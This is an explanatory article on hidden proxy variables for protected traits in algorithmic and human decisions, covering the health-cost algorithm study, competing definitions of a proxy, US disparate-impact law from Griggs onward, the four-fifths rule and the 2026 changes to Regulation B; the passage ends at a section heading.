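# Hidden proxies for protected traits in decisions by people, algorithms and language models

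## What a proxy variable is and why its users may not notice it

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, insurers and public bodies to base certain decisions on protected traits, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. A proxy variable, or proxy, is an input to a decision that stands in for a protected trait because it carries information about that trait. The standard example is a home address. Where Black and White families live in different neighbourhoods, anyone who knows an applicant's ZIP code (the US postal code) can make a reasonable guess at the applicant's race.

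People sometimes choose a proxy on purpose. US financial firms once refused to serve mostly Black districts, a practice known as redlining, and so excluded Black customers without asking about race. A hidden proxy is harder to deal with because the person or organisation using it does not know its role. A bank may buy a scoring program that weighs several hundred facts about each borrower and not know that some of those facts, taken together, sort borrowers by race.

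Many organisations respond by deleting the trait from their files. They rely on the idea of fairness through unawareness, which holds that a decision is fair with respect to a trait if the trait is not among its inputs. The main difficulty is redundant encoding, in which other data, singly or in combination, still encode the trait after it has been deleted. In an example from Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, an employer who never asks about sex can still infer it from a degree from Wellesley, a women's college. The employer can hardly stop looking at degrees. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that accurate decisions often need factors that correlate with a protected trait, and that there is no obvious cut-off for how much correlation should cause worry. Barocas and Selbst had already argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014, revised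 2016) that automated searches through large data sets turn up surprisingly useful regularities, some of which are "really just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality".

Such searches usually produce a predictive model. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, explains the idea with a spam filter. People label old e-mails as spam or not spam. These labelled e-mails are the training data, in which a computer finds the features that go with each label. The resulting set of correlations is the model, which predicts whether each new message is spam. The outcome it predicts is called the target variable, or label.

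A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers written instructions, called prompts. Many language models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Even if a language model that ranks job applications receives no field headed "race" or "sex", it still receives cues. A cue is a feature of a text, such as a first name, from which a reader or a model can infer a person's protected trait.

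### One input, several inputs, or the outcome itself

A proxy can be a single input, a combination of inputs, or the outcome that a system learns to predict. A single input is the easiest to check, because an auditor who knows people's race or sex can compare the input with that trait directly.

Combinations of inputs can defeat that check. Suppose a trait takes the value 0 or 1. One input is a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, and a second input equals 1 exactly when the trait and the toss differ. Neither input alone helps in guessing the trait, but the two together always reveal it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) uses this construction and also gives a more everyday case. The language a family speaks at home is much stronger evidence of whether the family immigrated when one also knows which country the home is in. A model that can only add up weighted inputs will miss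 a pattern that depends on the product of two of them, but a more flexible model may find it.

Deleting suspicious inputs therefore has limited effect. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that when a trait has predictive power that no permitted data capture more directly, banning its obvious proxies only leads a model to less intuitive ones. How far this happens in practice has to be tested, because a rich data set does not necessarily contain an accurate substitute for every trait removed from it. Lingwei Cheng and colleagues, in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested how well electronic health information reveals race and ethnicity. They found that the additional records contributed little and that the estimates of race remained noisy.

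Even a proxy that matches the trait imperfectly can do harm. Suppose there are 1,000 equally able applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. In the past, managers hired 60% of A and 30% of B. A neutral feature, Z, is present in 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The managers ignored Z, so within each group they hired applicants with and without it at the same rate.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
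|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with Z | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Hired, among those with Z | 240 | 30 | 270 (54%) |
| Applicants without Z | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Hired, among those without Z | 60 | 120 | 180 (36%) |

A model that has Z as its only input estimates a 54% chance of hiring for applicants with Z and 36% for the rest. If the employer accepts everyone above 50%, it hires all the applicants with Z and nobody else, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the two groups' hiring rates grows from 30 percentage points under the managers to 60.

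The cut-off widens the gap because it turns a modest difference in estimated odds into a yes or a no. The average estimate is 50.4% for group A and 39.6% for group B, so if the employer had selected each applicant at random, with a probability equal to their estimate, the gap would have shrunk to about 11 points. Deleting the group label did help a little. With the label as an input, the estimates would have been 60% for A and 30% for B, and the same cut-off would have admitted all of A and none of B.

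Nothing in the employer's records would look wrong, because the estimates exactly match past hiring. Managers did hire 54 of every 100 applicants with Z. But the model predicts who got hired, while the employer wants to know who is able, and in this example everyone is equally able.

A British medical school ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the school had more applicants than places, so it built a program to sort them and trained it on earlier admission files. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. The *British Medical Journal* wrote at the time that the program only reflected bias already in the system. Given the arithmetic above, "only" may understate the problem, since a program that reproduces an old pattern and then applies a cut-off can make the pattern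 worse.

### Health-care costs in place of medical need

A target variable can look much more innocent than the decisions the medical school learned from, which someone might have suspected of prejudice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients for extra-care programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

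Outside researchers seldom see how such a product works, but in this case they had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

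Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. To measure how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

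This happened because the algorithm predicted medical spending in the coming year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. On average they do, but Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to the relationship between Black patients and the health system, including lower trust and doctors' perceptions.

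"Proxy" has a second sense here, a substitute for the outcome that developers want to predict. Cost was a proxy for need, and it brought race into the decision because spending fell further short of need for Black patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the term "label bias" for training a model on such a substitute when it is biased.

Why had nobody noticed? One reason is that the usual check came out well. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome whatever their group. For a score R and an outcome Y, the condition is

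E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

With cost as Y, this roughly held. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as Y, it failed badly, but a buyer who thought of the product as a cost predictor had no reason to run that comparison. Cost was also the industry norm. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

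Review by doctors did little to help. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random at each level of the score would have made that figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers then trained new models on different targets, again without using race as an input. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They later contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost and left the rest of the design unchanged. Their measure of bias fell by 84%, without anyone having to search the inputs for racial proxies.

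However, finding such a problem requires knowing the patients' race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for spotting a distorted target and choosing a fairer one, and reports that it works on a sample of 1,024 patients. The sample was drawn to balance Black and White patients, so an organisation that records no racial data could not have produced it.

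Prince and Schwarcz describe several other reasons a firm may not notice that it is using a proxy. Its staff may lack the expertise to understand the model, or the model may be too complex for even experts to follow. The staff may also know which input raises the price but not why that input is predictive. A firm in that last position could publish its full list of inputs in good faith and still be using a hidden proxy.

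### Why definitions of a proxy disagree

So far, this section has described a proxy as an input that carries information about a protected trait. Researchers and courts disagree about what else, if anything, makes an input a proxy, and ZIP codes show how widely they disagree. Hellman, a law professor, describes a bank that is not allowed to consider race. Its algorithm, trained on data without racial labels, uses ZIP codes to predict who will repay a loan, and Black and Latino applicants disproportionately lose access to credit. Is ZIP code a proxy for race in this case?

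The loosest definition of a proxy, any variable that correlates with a protected trait, is far too broad. It covers a postcode wherever neighbourhoods differ by race, but it also covers a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, an example from the computer scientist Tschantz. The test result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is relying on its link to the disease, and it would be odd to accuse the doctor of using race. Correlations also change with the population. Tschantz imagines an input to a piece of software that correlates strongly with a trait in the United States as a whole, not at all in the state of Georgia, and strongly again in Atlanta, its capital. Under the loosest definition, whether that input counts as a proxy would depend on where the software is sold.

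Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact, the US term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. It occurs when the practice is useful to the firm at least partly because of that disproportionate effect. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are genetic variants that raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model also had applicants' genetic data, membership would probably stop predicting anything, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more may be Black, because it would predict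 claims just as well after controlling for race.

The feature Z in the hiring example fully meets this test, because Z predicts nothing once group membership is known. ZIP code is a less clear case. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that an input predict only because of its link with the trait, and concludes that their account does not cover the bank's ZIP codes, since ZIP codes also track wealth and income and would predict repayment among people of the same race. But Prince and Schwarcz's own wording, "at least in part", leaves open that ZIP code could be partly a proxy, if some of its predictive power comes from race and the bank's other data do not capture that part.

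A third approach is to examine the program's calculation. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) say that a model makes proxy use of a trait when some component of its calculation is both strongly associated with the trait and influential on the output. Suppose a town has two mostly White and two mostly Black ZIP codes. A bank that lends only in the White ones is using a proxy. A bank that lends in one White and one Black area, say because both are suburbs, is not, even though it could have worked out race from the same data. A third bank could hide its use of a proxy by approving only applicants from White areas who are keen to borrow and applicants from Black areas who are not. If exactly half the applicants in each area are keen, the bank approves half the applicants in every area, so approval rates are equal across races and a check on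 outcomes would not reveal the proxy. Datta and colleagues still count this as proxy use because the calculation contains a step that separates Black areas from White ones.

Datta and colleagues also require the association to run in both directions, which lets them isolate the part of an input that acts as the proxy. If only the last digit of a ZIP code tracked race, the proxy would be that digit and not the whole code. This precision requires access to the program's code, which applicants and most regulators do not have. They leave the question of which uses are wrong to a separate human judgment, since business necessity, for instance, can excuse some proxies.

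Other accounts depend on history. Hellman proposed, and later criticised, one in which an input is a proxy when it correlates with a trait because of past discrimination or injustice. ZIP code easily qualifies under this account, but the Facebook group does not, because people with a genetic risk would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. A strict reading of Prince and Schwarcz gives the opposite answer in both cases.

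Under US constitutional law, whether a variable counts as a proxy has depended on intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil-service jobs when about 98% of veterans were men. The Court declined to treat the law as sex discrimination because the legislature had not adopted it in order to disadvantage women. By this standard, the bank's ZIP codes are not a proxy for race, and neither is almost anything else a machine-learning system picks up by itself, so a proxy that its users haven't noticed would hardly ever count as one.

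Hellman doubts that any one meaning of "proxy" is the correct one, since people use the word in all these ways. She argues that people want to answer a practical question: should the law treat a decision based on ZIP code as if it were based on race, and demand the same strong justification? Answering it requires a theory of what discrimination is and why certain traits deserve protection, which correlations can't provide.

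*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, goes further and denies that any formal property makes a variable a racial proxy. US courts have treated geography and ancestry as racial proxies, but not pending criminal charges or hairstyles closely associated with race. The article attributes such choices to judges' "racial common sense" and argues that programmers now make them too, with little legal guidance. Intuition is unreliable here because online purchases or location data may track race more closely than ZIP code does. The article also questions whether race can be separated from its proxies at all, since officials long relied on ancestry, birthplace and religion to decide what race a person was.

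In Tschantz's view, the case for calling something proxy discrimination grows stronger as more of these elements are present: the input can reveal the trait, the model uses the input for that reason, and the decisions differ by group. He sets no threshold, but he warns that a rule against every input that is even weakly a proxy would disallow almost all classification.

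## Griggs v. Duke Power and the disparate-impact test

A constitutional test that requires intent, like the one in *Feeney*, rarely catches a proxy that nobody noticed. US employment law also covers some unintentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer can violate it without intending to discriminate. Such claims are called disparate-impact claims, as distinct from disparate-treatment claims, which generally require intent.

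### The diploma and the two tests

Duke Power ran a generating plant in Draper, North Carolina. When the case began, the plant had 95 employees, 14 of them Black, and 13 of those 14 took the case to the Supreme Court. Until Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965, the company openly kept Black workers in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the plant's other four departments.

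In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma from new hires in every department except Labor. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor in 1965, it made the diploma a condition of transferring out. On 2 July 1965, the day the Act took effect, it also began requiring new employees who wanted to work outside Labor to get satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. That September it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which is meant to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

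These rules did not mention race, but Black children in North Carolina had gone to inferior, segregated schools. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had also found that 58% of White candidates passed another employer's set of tests, which included the two Duke Power used, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

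The company had never seriously studied whether either requirement was related to the work. A vice-president testified that the company thought they would improve the overall quality of the workforce. But White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule worked satisfactorily and won promotions. Between July 1965 and November 1966, people without diplomas made up nearly the same share of the White employees promoted as of the White workforce as a whole. This doesn't prove that schooling was useless at the plant. The Court said only that the promotion record "suggests the possibility" that the company did not need the requirements, but the company had no evidence that it did.

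The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, and the Court of Appeals ruled for the company on that basis. The Supreme Court accepted the finding, noting in its support that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But it ruled for the workers, without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not redeem procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to measuring ability to do the job. He concluded that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not only the motives, and that employers had to show that a requirement had a "manifest relationship" to the job.

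Duke Power relied on a clause in Title VII that protects professionally developed ability tests. The Court agreed with the EEOC that the clause covers only job-related tests. Employers could still use tests and did not have to hire equal numbers from each group, but a test had to "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

Some people have doubted that Duke Power's motives were innocent, since it introduced the tests on the day the Act took effect. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel draws on this doubt to argue that disparate-impact claims should serve only to expose discrimination that was probably intentional. If this is right, the doctrine offers little protection against hidden proxies, because a firm that doesn't know about its proxy has no intention to expose. But this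 reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because the Court ruled for the workers while accepting that the company had not intended to discriminate.

### Who has to prove what

For some years after *Griggs* it was unclear how much each side had to prove. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-White, while most of the better jobs elsewhere in the company went to White workers. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough by itself to prove disparate impact, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. It also eased the burden on employers, who had only to produce some evidence of a business justification. The workers then had to persuade the court that the justification was inadequate.

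Congress undid that last change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but left the need to identify a specific practice in place. A case that goes to trial now has three steps:

1. The worker must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
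3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that an equally effective alternative would have less of a disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The side that has to persuade the court loses when the evidence is weak. Duke Power had no study of its requirements, so it would lose at the second step today. The vice-president's testimony might have been enough under *Wards Cove* to shift the burden back to the workers.

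Employers can use the business-necessity defence only against disparate-impact claims. An employer that chooses a requirement to keep a group out cannot use the defence, no matter how well the requirement predicts performance.

### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies use a ratio from the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) to judge whether a practice affects one group disproportionately. They divide that group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the result is below four-fifths, or 0.8, they generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact.

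Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screening program passes 200 of the men and 72 of the women.

| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Women | 200 | 72 | 36% |

The ratio is 36 ÷ 50 = 0.72, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The program would have had to pass 80 women to reach it. The ratios in *Griggs* were much lower, at 12 ÷ 34 = 0.35 for the diploma and 6 ÷ 58 = 0.10 for the tests.

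The ratio is unreliable when few people apply. If a firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Picking eight of those 20 applicants at random would produce a gap at least this large, in favor of either sex, about 65% of the time. When very many people apply, the ratio can stay above 0.8 even though chance could not plausibly explain the gap. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the firm accepts 50% of the men and 42% of the women, the ratio is 0.84, despite a shortfall of 800 women.

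Under the EEOC guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on a few people, and they may act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant. The four-fifths rule is therefore a rule of thumb for when agencies should look more closely, and a court can find a disparate impact whether the ratio is above or below 0.8. The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above 0.8, but the second group fails five times as often.

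The ratio also depends on who is counted. Suppose the employer in the table requires a driving licence, and that 320 of the men and 120 of the women have one, including everyone who passed. Among licence holders, 62.5% of the men and 60% of the women passed, so the ratio rises to 0.96. If the job involves driving, this is the fairer comparison. If it doesn't, the licence requirement may be what keeps women out, and comparing only licence holders hides that. Even the full list of applicants can mislead, because people who know they don't meet a requirement may never apply. In *Griggs* the Court avoided this problem by using census figures for the whole state.

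*Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a constitutional case that has brought the choice of comparison pool before the Supreme Court. A Maryland district began considering poverty at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American pupils at its selective middle schools fell. Lower courts dismissed a claim by parents because Asian American pupils were still not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool, so the parents would need a different baseline to show any harm.

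### Where the doctrine applies

The Constitution does not provide a disparate-impact claim. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a written test that they failed far more often than White applicants did. The Court held that a law or official practice does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. The claimant must also show a discriminatory purpose, a requirement the Court repeated in *Feeney*. Anyone who challenges a public body's use of a hidden proxy therefore usually has to rely on a statute.

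In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court extended *Griggs* to subjective employment decisions, allowing workers to bring disparate-impact claims against them. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, had applied for supervisory posts that went to White colleagues. The bank had no formal criteria for promotion and left the decisions to its supervisors' discretion. If *Griggs* had not covered such decisions, an employer could have avoided it by replacing its test with an interview.

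*Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) extended a weaker form of the doctrine to age. The city had given proportionally larger pay rises to junior police officers, who tended to be younger. The Court allowed the older officers to bring a disparate-impact claim but ruled against them because the city had based the rises on the need to match salaries elsewhere, which was a reasonable factor other than age.

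*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), by contrast, made disparate-impact rules harder to enforce. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money, and federal agencies had written rules under it against practices with discriminatory effects. Alabama gave its driving test only in English, which put many people born abroad at a disadvantage. The Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce the agencies' rules, so enforcement depended on whether the government chose to act.

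The Supreme Court addressed housing last, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A non-profit organisation claimed that a state agency was directing tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black city neighbourhoods and away from White suburbs. The Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but warned that a claimant must show not only a statistical disparity but also that the defendant's policy caused it. European law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination.

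### What happens when the proxy is hidden

The *Griggs* test suits hidden proxies well in one respect, because a worker only has to show that a practice has a disproportionate effect. The worker doesn't have to prove that the employer knew about the proxy or identify which input is acting as one, and the court doesn't have to resolve scholars' disagreements about what a proxy is.

Measuring a disparate impact takes data on the groups affected. The EEOC guidelines call for employers to keep records of how their procedures affect people by sex, race and ethnicity. They don't call for such records on religion, and they don't apply to age or disability, so proxies for those traits can go unmeasured. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that even where the data exist, an employer often won't know that its procedures have an adverse impact until it studies them. The office counts this against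 the guidelines because the study makes employers think about race, but it is also a reason to expect hidden proxies to last where nobody does the study.

An employer cannot always protect itself by keeping no records. If a group is underrepresented in its workforce and the employer has not kept the required data, agencies may infer that its selection process had an adverse impact. This rule has an effect only if agencies are willing to enforce it, and the federal government has been retreating from the disparate-impact doctrine since 2025.

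The worker also has to identify a particular practice. This was easy at Duke Power because the company had announced its requirements. It is harder with a program that scores applicants on several hundred facts, because the effect may come from a combination of inputs the worker has never seen. Under Title VII, if the worker shows that the parts of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The worker could then challenge the score without finding the proxy inside it.

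Someone has to suspect a problem before they can bring a disparate-impact claim. The Duke Power workers could see that the better departments were all White, and they knew which requirements stood in their way. A person turned down by a screening program usually knows only that they didn't get the job. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't adequately explain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), she still counts traditional civil rights law among the few tools available.

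An employer that finds a hidden proxy can be liable for how it responds. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a suit. It is therefore safer to look for proxies before people take the test.

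### When the proxy is an accurate predictor

The most serious doubt about the doctrine is that its second step might almost automatically allow a proxy that a machine picked because it predicts job performance. Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that an employer can justify a practice if it predicts job performance, and that data mining is designed to find such correlations.

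A variation on the earlier hiring example shows how this could happen. It has 500 people from group A and 500 from group B, and 80% of A and 20% of B again have the neutral feature Z. This time, group A has had better training, so 70% of its members do well in the job, compared with 50% of group B. Within each group, people with and without Z do equally well.

| | Group A: do well | Group B: do well | Both groups |
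|---|---|---|---|
| With Z | 280 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 330 of 500 (66%) |
| Without Z | 70 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 270 of 500 (54%) |

An employer who compares people with and without Z finds a real and statistically significant difference of 12 percentage points, all of which comes from group membership. If the employer hires only people with Z, the ratio of selection rates is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. At the second step of the test, however, the employer can present the study as a defence, because the EEOC guidelines accept evidence that a procedure is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance", and Z meets that standard. The same statistics would not have been a defence if the employer had used group membership openly.

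One reply is that the employer may have measured the wrong thing. In the earlier version of the example, Z predicted whom managers had hired but did not predict ability. A study based on past hiring would not satisfy the guidelines, which require evidence about job performance. Supervisors' ratings can have the same flaw if the supervisors are prejudiced. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined was accurate about costs but not about illness.

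Another reply is that an employer must show more than some correlation with performance. The guidelines require stronger evidence from an employer that ranks candidates by score than from one that only sets a pass mark, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. Courts have sometimes been strict about pass marks too. Philadelphia's transit authority required aspiring police officers to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* concerned what the authority had to show to justify that cutoff. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that the cutoff must reflect the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully, so it was not enough that faster runners made better officers. The authority later produced evidence that satisfied the court, and it kept the running requirement.

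The third step probably provides the best answer to the example. A test of the skills that group A learned in training would pick out the trained members of group B and reject the untrained members of group A, which Z cannot do. It could well predict performance better and exclude fewer people from B. Less discriminatory alternatives also exist in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues found one by changing their model's target, but they had the patients' records. A rejected applicant who must prove that an alternative is equally effective seldom has comparable data. Under the guidelines, employers should look for alternatives as part of any validity study, but the statute requires the worker to prove that one exists.

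How well these replies work depends on how strictly courts apply the words "job related" and "business necessity", which Congress did not define. The Office of Legal Counsel reads them so loosely that an employer loses only if a practice has no plausible connection to the job, and a worker's proposed alternative fails if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably open to debate. Z would easily pass that test. The office also says courts should presume that some requirements are job-related, including aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost over. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the office's opinion does not amend Title VII or stop workers from suing. Courts can therefore still hold employers to a stricter standard.

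Even a strict court would have to accept some proxies. If an input predicts job performance well enough to meet the standard, and no one can prove that a less harmful method would work equally well, Title VII allows the employer to keep using it even when it is known to be a proxy for a protected trait.

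## The 2026 US credit rule and proxies that nobody intended

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbade US lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added other traits, including race, religion, national origin and age. From 1977, Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the Act, applied the *Griggs* approach to credit, so for almost fifty years lenders faced much the same test as employers. An amended Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, now reads the Act as forbidding only intentional discrimination. On that reading, a lender does not violate the Act by using a proxy it did not intend, however large the effect.

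### The effects test and the comment that replaced it

Regulation B called disparate impact the "effects test". Under its official commentary, a lender could defend a practice with such an impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that less harmful means could not reasonably meet that need as well. In the commentary's example, a lender required a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men. The lender could probably keep the requirement if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

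The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on 22 April 2026, deletes this passage. Under the new comment 6(a)-2, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they function as proxies for protected traits and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those traits.

Suppose a lender's model, trained on past repayments, gives lower scores to applicants who have recently changed their phone number, and immigrants from one country change numbers unusually often. The two versions of Regulation B treat this input as follows.

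| Situation | Effects test | New comment 6(a)-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The lender added the input to keep these immigrants out | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The model picked up the input and nobody knows whom it affects | Unlawful, unless it meets a business need that a less harmful method would not meet as well | Lawful |
| The lender learns of the effect but keeps the input because it predicts repayment | Unlawful, with the same exception | Probably lawful |

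The last row depends on what "intention" means. If courts follow *Feeney*, where foreseeing the harm to women was not the same as intending it, a lender that discovers a proxy can keep using it. The lender's knowledge could still count as evidence of intent, especially if the proxy did little to predict repayment.

The new comment mainly affects proxies that a lender could not have justified under the effects test or could have replaced at little cost.

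Lenders may also become less likely to find their hidden proxies. The CFPB expects them to save money on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact, which includes the tests that could reveal a hidden proxy. Two consultancies that do this work, BLDS and SolasAI, have joined the National Fair Housing Alliance, a non-profit, in suing the agency. According to the Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the consultancies have already lost business because of the rule. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim is consistent with the agency's prediction that lenders would spend less on testing.

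Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as home loans, so lenders that want to test their own decisions often estimate it from information such as names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still use this "proxy analysis". The agency declined, saying that such guidance would probably be too detailed for a regulation.

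Fixing a hidden proxy could itself create a legal risk, because comment 6(a)-2 also covers an intention to advantage people based on a protected trait. If the lender in the example replaced the phone-number input to help the immigrants, a rejected applicant might call the replacement an intentional proxy. The claim could well fail, since the lender would apply the new criterion to everyone. But the lender would have to explain its motive, and a competitor that had never looked for proxies would not.

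### Whether the Act covers effects

The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text "refers to the consequences of actions" and when that reading fits their purpose. Title VII forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed traits.

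The National Fair Housing Alliance points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* when it described the barriers that Title VII removes. The CFPB answers that the *Griggs* Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably. This is a fair answer, and it makes the phrase weak evidence for either side.

Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, is harder for the CFPB to explain. It forbids discrimination "because of" race and the other listed traits without mentioning effects, yet the Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB distinguishes it from the credit Act by pointing to a neighbouring exemption for property appraisers, which would serve no purpose if section 805(a) covered only intentional discrimination. The credit Act has no similar exemption, but the Court explained its reading of section 805(a) so briefly that nobody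 can be sure how much that reading depended on the exemption.

Critics also cite the Act's clause on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was "intentional". This suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB replies that the clause may refer to degrees of intent, and it counts reckless disregard of the law as a form of intentional behaviour. A borrower might use that remark against a lender that had ignored obvious signs of a proxy, but recklessness falls well short of the intention that comment 6(a)-2 describes.

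The critics have a stronger argument from the Act's history. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and it named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, adopted the effects test the following year. Supporters of the new rule object that committee reports are not law and that this one came two years after Congress had chosen the key wording. The timing objection is weak, because Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976 and only then added race.

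In 1995 and 1997, Congress considered bills that would have required evidence of intent beyond statistics, but passed neither. The CFPB gives little weight to their failure, which is reasonable because bills fail for many reasons. It also plays down the court decisions. By its count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act with little analysis, and two more have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. By contrast, nine appeals courts had accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act when Congress amended that law, and the Supreme Court took this as support for its own reading.

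### Intent, racial balancing and cost

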